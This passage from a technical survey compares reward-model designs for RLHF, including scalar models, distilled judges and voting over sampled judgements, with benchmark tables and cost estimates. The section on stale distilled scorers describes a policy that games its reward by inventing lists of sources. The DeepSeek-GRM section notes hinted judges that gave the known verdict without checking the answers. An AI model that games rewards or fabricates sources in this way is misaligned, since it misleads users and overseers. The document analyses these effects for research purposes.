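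PPO gave much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had one of the highest benchmark scores. This could happen even when both starting models descended from the same Llama base model, because their later training differed too much. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own policy's starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Developers who do this have to pay for the training.

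The effect of the starting model also varies by subject. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, whatever preference data the researchers used.

### Scalar models with far more data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest argument for reward models that need little compute. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after checking. They then trained eight ordinary scalar models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the pairs they kept.

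People checked the first pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a scalar model and looked for human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with low confidence. For each one, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs, with more for worse mistakes. A group of language models labelled these, using similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs.

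The rest of the process was automatic. If the scalar model agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the label. Otherwise, language models decided. A second scalar model, trained only on human-checked pairs, served as a further filter.

| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B (Qwen) | Scalar | 85.2 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
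| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B (Qwen) | Scalar | 90.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen) | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| J1, 70B | Judge | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | not available |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version beat a reasoning judge almost nine times its size on all three benchmarks in the table. It also did well on RewardBench 2, where about 70% of prompts come from previously unreleased user conversations, so memorised prompts are unlikely to explain its lead. An experimental version was also trained on pairs from the 14 million rejected ones, with their labels reversed, and its average score rose to 88.6.

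The amount of data matters less than its quality. In an earlier experiment, training on 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the small starting set, while training on about 290,000 checked pairs was enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. In a separate comparison, giving the annotators guidelines and tools raised the gain from 0.4 to 3.2 points.

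Shrinking a reward model lowers its accuracy more in some domains than in others. On RewardBench 2, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen version scored lower than the 8-billion one by 5 points in mathematics, 10 in safety, 22 in factuality, and 39 on questions with several equally good answers. A small model can store fewer facts, and more preference data doesn't fully make up for that.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't give the cost of training. If each prompt with its answer is 1,000 tokens, one pass over 26 million pairs would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs for an 8-billion-parameter model. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, or $4,300 at $2.50 an hour. Repeating the human labelling would probably cost far more.

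### One-token answers to a stated principle

A Skywork model scores answers by a fixed standard of quality, so a developer who first wants shorter answers and later wants more detailed ones would have to retrain it. *RLBFF* describes a scalar model that takes a principle, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", along with the prompt and answer. It outputs one token indicating whether the answer satisfies the principle.

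The training data came from people's written comments. The researchers began with 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three comments per answer. A language model turned the comments into principles, each with a yes or no for whether the answer satisfied it, and had to quote the words that supported each one. This produced 1.2 million principles. The researchers dropped those that an answer only partly satisfied, and kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised something similar. About 100,000 remained, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority view matched the extracted principle and verdict in 89% of cases.

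The best reward models trained on this data scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench. The project also included judges that write out their reasoning, so the one-token model may have scored lower. Both benchmarks mainly test correctness and barely measure how well a model follows other kinds of principles. The researchers therefore built PrincipleBench, a test of 487 examples based on human annotations of problems such as repetition, missing information and awkward formatting.

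A large reward model needs a lot of compute even if it outputs only one token. The researchers compared their scalar model with others of similar size, which had 70 billion parameters. A model this size needs about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to read a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, about five times as many as an 8-billion-parameter judge needs to read the same text and write a 1,000-token critique. In the worked step from the previous section, the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 860 seconds of chip time and the small judge about 310. Checking several principles takes more compute, although the server can reuse most of its work if the principle comes last in the input.

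### Small models trained on a judge's verdicts

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's output. The developer pays the expensive judge to assess a fixed set of answers and then trains a cheaper model to reproduce the results. If the judge gives scores, a scalar model can learn to predict them by minimising the squared error:

loss = average of (judge's score − scorer's score)²

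*Multi-Head ProbeRM*, for example, describes a model that predicts two large language models' ratings and runs almost as fast as an ordinary scalar model.

Another approach keeps the reasoning but uses a smaller judge. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) selected 20,000 varied examples from more than 4 million public ones. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged each example against a written rubric, and the researchers discarded about 6,000 where its verdict differed from the existing label. They then trained judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for the remaining 14,000 examples, or for only the 4,000 most difficult.

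Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter judge took about 8 H100-hours. Training it with reinforcement learning took about 112 H100-hours and raised its RM-Bench score only from 83.5% to 83.8%.

The benefit varied by subject. The first four columns below come from RM-Bench, and the last comes from a test of whether summaries are faithful to their source.

| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Faithful summaries |
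|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 64.3 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 85.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, after | 67.9 | 93.0 | 74.7 | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, before | 76.4 | 88.0 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, after | 73.4 | 93.8 | 79.1 | 89.5 | 68.5 |

Both judges improved greatly in mathematics and code. The smaller one lost 9 points on summaries, and the larger one got worse at chat, safety and summaries. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 60.4% on the summaries, so the judges may have learned this weakness from it. A developer who distils a judge should test the result in every domain that matters.

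These judges still write out their reasoning, and their accuracy depends on it. When Anugraha and colleagues left the reasoning traces out of the training data, the 14-billion-parameter judge's RM-Bench score fell from 83.5% to 71.2%. This suggests that a few thousand verdicts may not be enough to train a good scorer that outputs only a number. The Skywork scalar models do very well without reasoning, but they needed hundreds of thousands of checked pairs to overtake the older models.

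The judge's verdicts also need checking. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts differed from about 30% of the labels in *R3*, and labelling by language models alone barely improved Skywork-Reward-V2. Without independent labels, the small model will reproduce the judge's mistakes and make others of its own.

### When distillation pays for itself

The worked example from the previous section needs 2,048 judgements per step, or 2,048,000 over 1,000 steps. Suppose the developer instead pays the judge to score 100,000 answers once and trains an 8-billion-parameter scalar model on the results. The number of judgements at which this breaks even is

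one-off cost ÷ (price of a judge's verdict − price of a scalar score)

At the illustrative prices used earlier ($0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written), a verdict costs $0.00275 with one critique and $0.065 with 32. Writing the 100,000 answers takes about 3 H100-hours, and training the scorer on them takes about 5.

| | One critique per answer | 32 critiques per answer |
|---|---|---|
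| **Without distillation:** judge scores every rollout | $5,630 | $132,600 |
| **With distillation:** judge scores 100,000 answers | $275 | $6,475 |
| Writing the answers and training the scorer | $20 | $20 |
| Scorer scores every rollout | $69 | $69 |
| Total with distillation | $364 | $6,564 |
| Break-even point | 53 steps | 49 steps |

Distillation saves money after about 50 steps in both cases, because nearly all of its cost comes from the 100,000 verdicts. Over the full run, it costs between a fifteenth and a twentieth as much as calling the judge every time. A developer who makes several similar runs can save more by reusing the scorer.

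Distilling a judge saves little money if the judge is small and runs on the developer's own chips. The 8-billion-parameter judge from the previous section would take about 86 H100-hours, or $215, to write one critique for every rollout. Distilling it into a scalar model of the same size would cut the cost to about $100. Saving $115 doesn't justify less accurate rewards, and an engineer's time would cost more than that.

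These figures also assume that the scorer is accurate enough. If it ranks answers much less accurately than the judge, the policy may need more training steps or end up worse. A benchmark score doesn't measure how accurate a small scorer remains when a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

### Why a distilled scorer goes stale

The reward model learns from answers that the policy generated before training. Each update moves the policy further from those answers and towards features that the reward model scores too highly.

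For example, suppose that answers with a list of sources were usually accurate in the original 100,000. The scorer may learn to give a higher score to any answer with such a list. The policy then learns to add one every time and starts to invent sources, and the scorer still rewards the list even though it no longer indicates accuracy. A judge that reasons about each answer has some chance of detecting a false source, although it can also miss one.

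Collecting new verdicts during the run remedies this. If the judge scores 10,000 fresh rollouts after every 100 steps and the scorer trains on them, the nine updates add about $260 to the one-critique example, bringing the total to about $620. That is still a ninth of the cost of using the judge throughout. If the scorer needed 100,000 new verdicts every 50 steps, distillation would save nothing.

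A developer can find out how often to update by comparing the scorer with the judge on recent rollouts. A sample of 200 pairs costs about $1.10 at one critique per answer and is large enough to reveal a fall in agreement from 85% to 75%. Liu and colleagues also recommend watching for changes in the score distribution and for answers that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

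### What it costs to train a reward model

Generating the training data often takes much more compute than training the reward model. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. Labeling the steps automatically with a tree search, which generates many possible continuations of a solution, took about 2,457 A100 GPU-hours. Training the reward model took about 120. A simpler version trained on the same search results took 84, so a developer who already has the data can try several designs with little additional compute.

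Other projects in the survey by Liu and colleagues vary widely:

- *StepWiser* needed 14 days on eight A100s to build its data, or about 2,700 GPU-hours.
- *Reward-SQL*, which covers database queries, needed 72 GPU-hours for data and 28 for training.
- *Athena-PRM* needed 10 hours on eight AMD chips for its data, where a standard sampling method would have taken 20 days.
- *VersaPRM* paid under $100 for synthetic data covering subjects such as law, philosophy and biology, and this improved its accuracy in those areas.

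The last of these is encouraging for a developer with many domains, because it suggests that covering a known gap can take few resources. However, many papers don't report the resources used for data or training, and few count the hours people spent labeling. Reward models trained by reinforcement learning tend to need the most training compute, since they must generate and score new text throughout.

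### Choices by domain, volume and labels

The choices below follow from these results and prices. "Few" judgements means fewer than about 100,000, the number at which distillation became worthwhile in the worked example.

| Domain | Judgements needed | Labels available | Sensible first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths or code with reference answers or tests | Any number | Answer keys or unit tests | A checking program, with no reward model |
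| Chat, safety, staying on topic | Millions | Public preference pairs | A scalar model of about 8B, trained from the policy's own starting model |
| Factual questions | Millions | Fact-checked pairs | A scalar model of 8B or more, since small ones lose the most here |
| Hard reasoning or code without answer keys | Few | None, or a small test set | A strong reasoning judge |
| Hard reasoning or code without answer keys | Millions | Thousands of checked verdicts | A small distilled judge that still reasons |
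| A narrow new domain | Millions | 1,000 to 5,000 pairs and plenty of unlabelled text | A one-token generative model trained in two stages, like GRAM |
| Criteria that change between projects | Millions | Written human feedback | A one-token model that takes a principle as input |
| Any domain where a judge is accurate but too expensive | Millions | Labels to check the judge's verdicts | A distilled scalar model, with fresh verdicts during the run |
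| Exact instructions on wording or format | Any number | None needed | A checking program for each instruction |

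## Sampling several judgements and combining them

A developer can often get better rewards from an existing judge, without retraining it, by sampling several judgements of the same answers and combining them, which is called voting. Voting doesn't help a scalar model, which returns the same score every time. The best-known test of voting for general-purpose rewards used DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge's average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sample to 71.0% with 32. Adding a second model to discard poor judgements raised it to 72.8%.

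### How DeepSeek-GRM judges answers

DeepSeek-GRM takes a prompt and one or more answers. It first writes principles, which are criteria for judging answers to that prompt. It then critiques the answers against these principles and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Because each answer gets its own score, the same format works for one answer, a pair or a longer list.

The researchers chose to use principles after a small experiment. GPT-4o wrote principles for each question and used them to judge the answers. The researchers then kept the principles that had led to the right verdict. On a set of difficult chat questions, the ordinary 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with the selected ones. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the selected ones. Selecting the principles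 required knowing the right verdicts, so the results probably overstate the benefit of better principles, but they suggested that a judge might improve by learning to write them.

### The two training stages

Training started from Gemma 2 27B. In the first stage, rejective fine-tuning, an older DeepSeek model wrote three judgements for each example in the preference data. The researchers threw out every judgement that did not give the best answer the highest score. They also dropped examples on which all three judgements were right, because these were too easy to add much to the training.

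For some hard examples, none of the three judgements was right, so the researchers also sampled one judgement per example with the best answer revealed in the prompt. These hinted judgements sometimes gave the known verdict without checking the answers, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers then trained the model to imitate about 186,000 of the surviving judgements, mixing in 1.07 million general instruction examples.

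The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the judge itself as the policy. It wrote four judgements of each example, and a simple rule rewarded them:

reward = +1 if the best answer got the highest score, with no tie; −1 otherwise

For an example with a single answer, the score had to match a label of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. When there are two answers, the reward ignores the size of the gap between their scores, so scores of 9 and 2 earn the same reward as 6 and 5. The researchers used a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, because with a weak one the judge collapsed on some kinds of prompts.

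The two stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 A100s, or about 2,460 and 2,000 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9%. When the researchers left the sampled judgements out of the first stage, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, so it can make up for much of the effect of the missing judgements.

### Summing scores and discarding poor judgements

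To combine k samples, Liu, Wang and colleagues add up the scores that each answer received:

total for an answer = score in sample 1 + score in sample 2 + … + score in sample k

The answers are shuffled before each sample, so that a preference for whichever answer comes first tends to cancel out. Summing the scores also gives finer rewards. One sample can give only ten different scores, while the total of 32 samples can be any whole number from 32 to 320.

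Some sampled judgements rely on irrelevant principles or contain mistakes, and a plain sum gives them the same weight as the good ones. The researchers therefore trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that takes the prompt, the answers and a judgement, and predicts whether the judgement is correct. They trained it on judgements from the first stage and from DeepSeek-GRM itself, labelled by whether the best answer had received the top score. By default, the system sums only the scores from the half of the judgements that the meta reward model rates highest.

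Here is a made-up example in which answer A is better:

| Sample | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Sum of all four | 26 | 27 | |
| Sum of samples 1 and 2 | 15 | 12 | |

B wins the plain vote by one point. With the two lowest-rated samples gone, A wins.

The meta reward model also has 27 billion parameters, but it scores judgements without generating text, so it adds less chip time than producing the judgements does. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, instead uses such a model during training, to reward a judge for good critiques as well as correct verdicts. The resulting judge picked better answers in mathematics, coding and chat than one rewarded only for correct verdicts.

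### What voting gained

The researchers tested DeepSeek-GRM on four benchmarks: RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The scalar baseline is a Bradley–Terry model they trained from the same Gemma model on compatible data. "Greedy" means a single judgement in which the model always writes the most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

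| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar baseline | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 1 sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 samples | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 samples | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 samples, meta reward model | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
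| 32 samples, meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Voting over 32 samples scored 3.1 points higher than a single sampled judgement but only 1.1 points higher than a greedy one, because random sampling made a single judgement 2 points worse. A developer who currently uses greedy judgements should therefore expect the smaller gain.

The first eight samples provided 2.7 of the 3.1 points gained. The other 24, which make up three-quarters of the generated text, added 0.4. Adding the meta reward model to eight samples gained 1.4 points, so it was a much better use of compute than quadrupling the number of samples to 32.

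Writing principles also helped. With a greedy judgement, a version of DeepSeek-GRM that didn't write them scored 67.5%, 2.4 points less than the full model. Going from a greedy judgement to eight samples added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without. This small difference gives little support to Liu, Wang and colleagues' suggestion that varied principles make voting more effective by having the model judge the answers from different angles.

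### Where the scalar baseline won

The scalar baseline beat DeepSeek-GRM on both halves of PPE, and by 66.7% to 59.8% on PPE Correctness. The gap varied widely across the five sources of its questions:

| Source of the answers | Scalar baseline | DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 32 samples | 32 samples, meta reward model | Greedy, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 98.2 |
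| MATH (mathematics) | 73.2 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 56.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 99.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 68.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 86.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.0 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 75.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM did no better than guessing on code, even with voting over 32 samples. Voting can average out random errors in a judge's assessments, but this judge apparently could not distinguish working programs from broken ones at all. Its accuracy on code rose to 86.6% when the prompt included a reference answer.

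The meta reward model helped most on tasks with exact instructions. On PPE Correctness as a whole, keeping only the highest-rated of 32 judgements scored 65.2%, better than summing the best 16. On RMB, the same choice lowered the score by 5 points. The meta reward model is a scalar model that sees the answers, so some of its benefit may come from the same ability that made the scalar baseline strong on PPE Correctness. If so, a developer could get part of that benefit by adding a scalar model's score to the judge's.

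Stronger judges do much better on these questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined the verdicts of all the language models they had used to label data for Skywork-Reward-V2. This ensemble scored 89.6% on PPE Correctness and 87.8% on JudgeBench, beating their best scalar model on both. That 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the ensemble on most other benchmarks, including PPE Preference (79.8% against 75.7%) and RewardBench 2 (86.5% against 83.2%).

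### Why more votes stop helping

If each vote is right with probability p and the votes are independent, the chance that the majority of k votes is right is

P(majority right) = sum over all m > k/2 of C(k, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ

plus half the chance of a tie when k is even. C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose which m votes are right. With p = 0.68, eight votes would be right 85% of the time and 32 votes 98% of the time. DeepSeek-GRM reached 70.6% and 71.0%. Its samples evidently make the same mistakes on the same questions.

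The calculation is only a rough guide. The 68% figure is an average over four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM sums scores instead of counting votes, and some RMB questions have more than two answers. The labels also limit accuracy, particularly on PPE Preference, where they come from individual people's votes and even an ideal judge would disagree with some of them. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain fully. On PPE Correctness, where the labels are mostly objective, the majority of 32 independent votes, each with a 59.5% chance of being right, would be right about 86% of the time, while DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy was 60.4%.

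Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives a better model of what happens. For each question, the judge has some probability q of giving the right verdict, and repeated samples are independent draws with that probability. If q is above one half, more votes make the majority more likely to be right. If q is below one half, more votes make it more likely to be wrong. With unlimited votes, accuracy approaches

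share of questions with q > ½ + half the share with q = ½

Suppose a judge has q = 0.9 on seven questions out of ten and q = 0.17 on the other three. A single vote is right 68% of the time, eight votes 70.4% and 32 votes 70.0%. These numbers are made up, but they come close to DeepSeek-GRM's results. Extra votes add little here, even though every sample is an independent draw, because the judge is usually wrong about three of the questions and asking it again mostly produces the same mistake.

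More capable models can be even more consistent in their errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models the American law school admission test and sampled five answers to each question. On one 77-question test, GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times for 97.4% of questions, and voting changed nothing. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of its first answers. The test involves answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that repeated its mistakes this way would gain just as little from voting.

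Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the samples differ more but can make each one worse. When Liu raised the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.2 to 2.0 on a task of recognising duplicate questions, single-vote accuracy fell, but the effect of using five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points. *VideoRewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for video, attributes an earlier failure of voting to a temperature of 0.2 and recommends 1.0 for most such models. It also found that nine votes improved a judge trained with reinforcement learning by 14.3% and a model without that training by 5.5%.

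The greedy judgement isn't always as strong as it was for DeepSeek-GRM. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority of three sampled ratings agreed with people better than a typical single rating did, and switching off sampling made the ratings worse. A developer has to compare a single sampled judgement, a majority vote and a greedy judgement on the judge they plan to use.

### Panels of different models

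Samples from different models should share fewer errors than samples from one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kohli recorded which questions each judge got wrong, measured the average correlation φ between pairs of judges, and converted it into an equivalent number of independent votes:

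effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On 1,000 RewardBench questions, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was 0.44, so the nine judges amounted to 2.0 effective votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. If φ stays the same, adding more judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.3 here.

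The same formula applies to repeated samples from one model. For the made-up judge above, the correlation between two samples is 0.52, so 32 samples give about 1.9 effective votes. Later samples therefore do little to reduce random variation, though the formula doesn't directly predict accuracy.

Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's typical errors. On four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. On a separate test of whether one sentence follows from another, asking the judges for written reasoning increased the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

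*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to check labels for online shopping data, found a similar correlation. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. This panel did beat every individual judge. A panel seems most useful when its members are about equally good, because weaker judges that make the same mistakes can outvote a clearly superior one. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to check whether one judge is clearly superior.

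### Does sampling beat a larger model?

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared sampling more judgements with using a larger judge. They trained a version of DeepSeek-GRM from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. On RewardBench, this larger judge scored 88.4% with greedy decoding, and the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% with 32 combined samples. They concluded that inference-time scaling can outperform increasing model size.

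The larger model needs less compute than its size suggests. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. According to DeepSeek (2024), it activates 37 billion of its parameters per token. The smaller judge uses all 27 billion every time, so for judgements of equal length, sampling takes

32 × 27 ÷ 37 ≈ 23 times as many FLOPs

The ratio is lower if the server stores its computation on the input and reuses it for every sample. The table assumes a 500-token prompt, two 1,000-token answers and 1,000-token judgements. Because the system shuffles the answers, the server must process the pair in both orders.

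| Judge | RewardBench | FLOPs, no reuse | FLOPs, with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671B, greedy | 88.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 27B, greedy | 86.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 27B, 8 samples | 87.7 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 27B, 32 samples | 88.5 | 23 | 7.7 |
| 27B, 8 samples, meta reward model | 89.8 | 12 | 5.4 |

Sampling the smaller judge saves memory instead. At two bytes per parameter, that judge takes up 54 GB and fits on one 80 GB chip. The larger one takes up 671 GB even at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least nine of these chips. In a large batch, different tokens also use different parts of the larger model, so the chips fetch most of it from memory. The difference in chip time is therefore probably smaller than the difference in FLOPs. Sampling may be the only option for a developer with one or two chips, but a developer with a large cluster and millions of answers to judge would probably do better with the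 larger model.

The accuracy comparison also gives the smaller judge an advantage, because the researchers lacked the resources to give the larger one reinforcement learning or more than 50,000 sampled judgements to imitate. Before its own reinforcement learning, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 84.5% with a greedy judgement and 85.3% with eight samples. That is 3 points below the larger model, even though the smaller judge had learned from more than three times as many sampled judgements. The 88.5% therefore reflects better training as well as voting. The comparison covers only one of the four benchmarks.

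### Why GPT-5.4 gained more

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found a much larger benefit from combining judgements. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge answers on RewardBench 2, excluding questions with several right answers. The model rated each question's four answers separately from 1 to 10, with a short explanation but no extended reasoning. Averaging eight ratings per answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input only once.

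They also added one sentence to the prompt describing what mattered for each type of question. For mathematics, for example, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. This raised the score by 3.0 points and the monetary cost by about a tenth. With both techniques, the judge scored 83.6%.

Most of the gain from averaging comes from the way the test treats ties. Lail and Markham count a question as correct only if the right answer has the highest average score by itself. Whole-number ratings often tie, and every tie counts as a mistake. Splitting the results into three outcomes makes the effect visible:

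| Ratings per answer | Right answer first | Tie | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| 1, with added sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| 8, with added sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging eight ratings instead of using one cut ties by 15.9 percentage points, while correct verdicts rose by 9.8 points and outright mistakes by 6.1. The gain would be smaller if ties were broken at random. If every tie were between the right answer and one other, one rating would score 81.9% and eight would score 83.8%, a gain of only 1.9 points. If every tie were among all four answers, the gain would be 5.8 points. DeepSeek-GRM's evaluation breaks ties at random, which helps explain its smaller gain. DeepSeek-GRM also reads the answers together, so it can avoid ties by giving them different scores.

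The difference in sampling temperature may also matter. Lail and Markham used a temperature of 1.0, against 0.5 for DeepSeek-GRM. When they set it to zero, which still produced slightly different ratings, combining eight ratings gained 4.6 points instead of 9.8. GPT-5.4 is also far stronger than Gemma 2 27B and may lean towards the right answer on more questions, which would raise the maximum accuracy that voting can reach.

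Breaking ties still helps training, because the policy learns nothing from a group of equal scores. Averages of 7.1, 6.8, 7.4 and 7.0 provide a ranking, though only a partly reliable one, and GRPO enlarges such small differences.

Adding the sentence to the prompt raised accuracy by exactly as much as it reduced ties, and left the share of mistakes unchanged. Accuracy rose most in mathematics, by 12 points, and rose by 3.3 points in safety. The method is an attractive first step because it adds so little compute, but the test was an easy one because Lail and Markham knew which category each question belonged to, and their sentences closely match what each category measures. A developer with mixed prompts would have to sort them by category first, or have the judge write its own criteria as DeepSeek-GRM does.

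Smaller models gained more from averaging:

| Judge | 1 rating | 2 ratings | 3 ratings | 5 ratings | 8 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Eight ratings from nano matched one from the full model at 0.4 times the cost. Eight ratings from mini with the added sentence matched eight from the full model at about a quarter of the cost. The best result, 85.8%, came from eight ratings by Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 with the added sentence, at 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 rating. In this study, a small model sampled several times was clearly better value than a large one, unlike in the FLOP comparison for DeepSeek-GRM. However, prices aren't a direct measure of compute, and the tie rule exaggerates the benefit of averaging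 for every model.

With GPT-5.4, three ratings give about two-thirds of the gain from eight. Eight ratings cost five times as much as one, so three would probably cost a little over twice as much as one.

### Finer scores from a single judgement

A developer can also break ties without sampling. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. If it gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the expected score is 7.4, and calculating it takes only one call. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the expected score outperformed the most probable score in every setting they tested, whether the judge scored answers one at a time, in pairs or in lists.

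This works less well for judges that reason in writing. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning can collapse the spread of probabilities, presumably because the critique already implies a particular score before the judge writes it. A different critique might have led to a different score, which only sampling several critiques would reveal. A developer can combine the two methods. In the DeepSeek-GRM experiments, an ordinary pairwise judge scored 67.6% with eight plain votes and 68.1% when the researchers weighted the votes by their probabilities. Using the probabilities also requires access to them, which not every commercial provider offers.

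### A test with two judgements per question

Liu's analysis offers a cheap way to find out whether voting is worthwhile. The developer runs the judge twice on a few hundred pairs of answers with known labels, and counts how often the two verdicts disagree and how often both are wrong. Two rules then apply to majority voting with three samples:

- Accuracy can't change by more than half the disagreement rate.
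- If the judge is right more than half the time, voting is certain to help when disagreements are more than twice as common as double mistakes.

In one of Liu's tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at low temperature disagreed with itself on only 0.6% of questions, so using three votes could add at most about 0.3 points. In two other tests, which used different models at a temperature of 2.0, the second rule predicted a benefit, and adding a third vote confirmed it, with gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points.

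Many judges will fall between the two rules. The made-up judge from earlier gives two different verdicts on 21% of questions and is wrong both times on another 21%, so the second rule does not guarantee a gain, although three votes would add 2.2 points. The counts also vary by chance in a small sample, and the rules apply only to two-way verdicts, not to summed scores. In these cases the developer can sample eight judgements per pair and compare the first one, the first three combined and all eight combined with the labels. At the illustrative prices used earlier, two judgements of each of 500 pairs cost about $3 and eight cost about $9, far less than unnecessary votes on two million rollouts.

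## Letting the judge reason for longer

A developer can also use inference compute on one long judgement instead of several short ones. The judge might solve the problem itself, check each answer against its own solution and reconsider before giving a verdict. Longer reasoning helps most in mathematics, code and logic. In chat and safety, it helps less reliably and sometimes lowers accuracy. Much of the improvement that papers attribute to reasoning comes from the training that went with it.

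### Training a judge on its verdicts

Preference datasets rarely contain examples of good reasoning about which answer is better, but they do label the preferred answer, and a program can compare a judge's verdict with that label. Researchers can therefore train judges by reinforcement learning, as in the second stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training. They reward each judgement according to whether its verdict matches the label, without grading the reasoning. Four projects that first appeared in 2025 use this method: *RM-R1*, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), *J1* by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), and *Think-J* by Huang, He and colleagues (2026).

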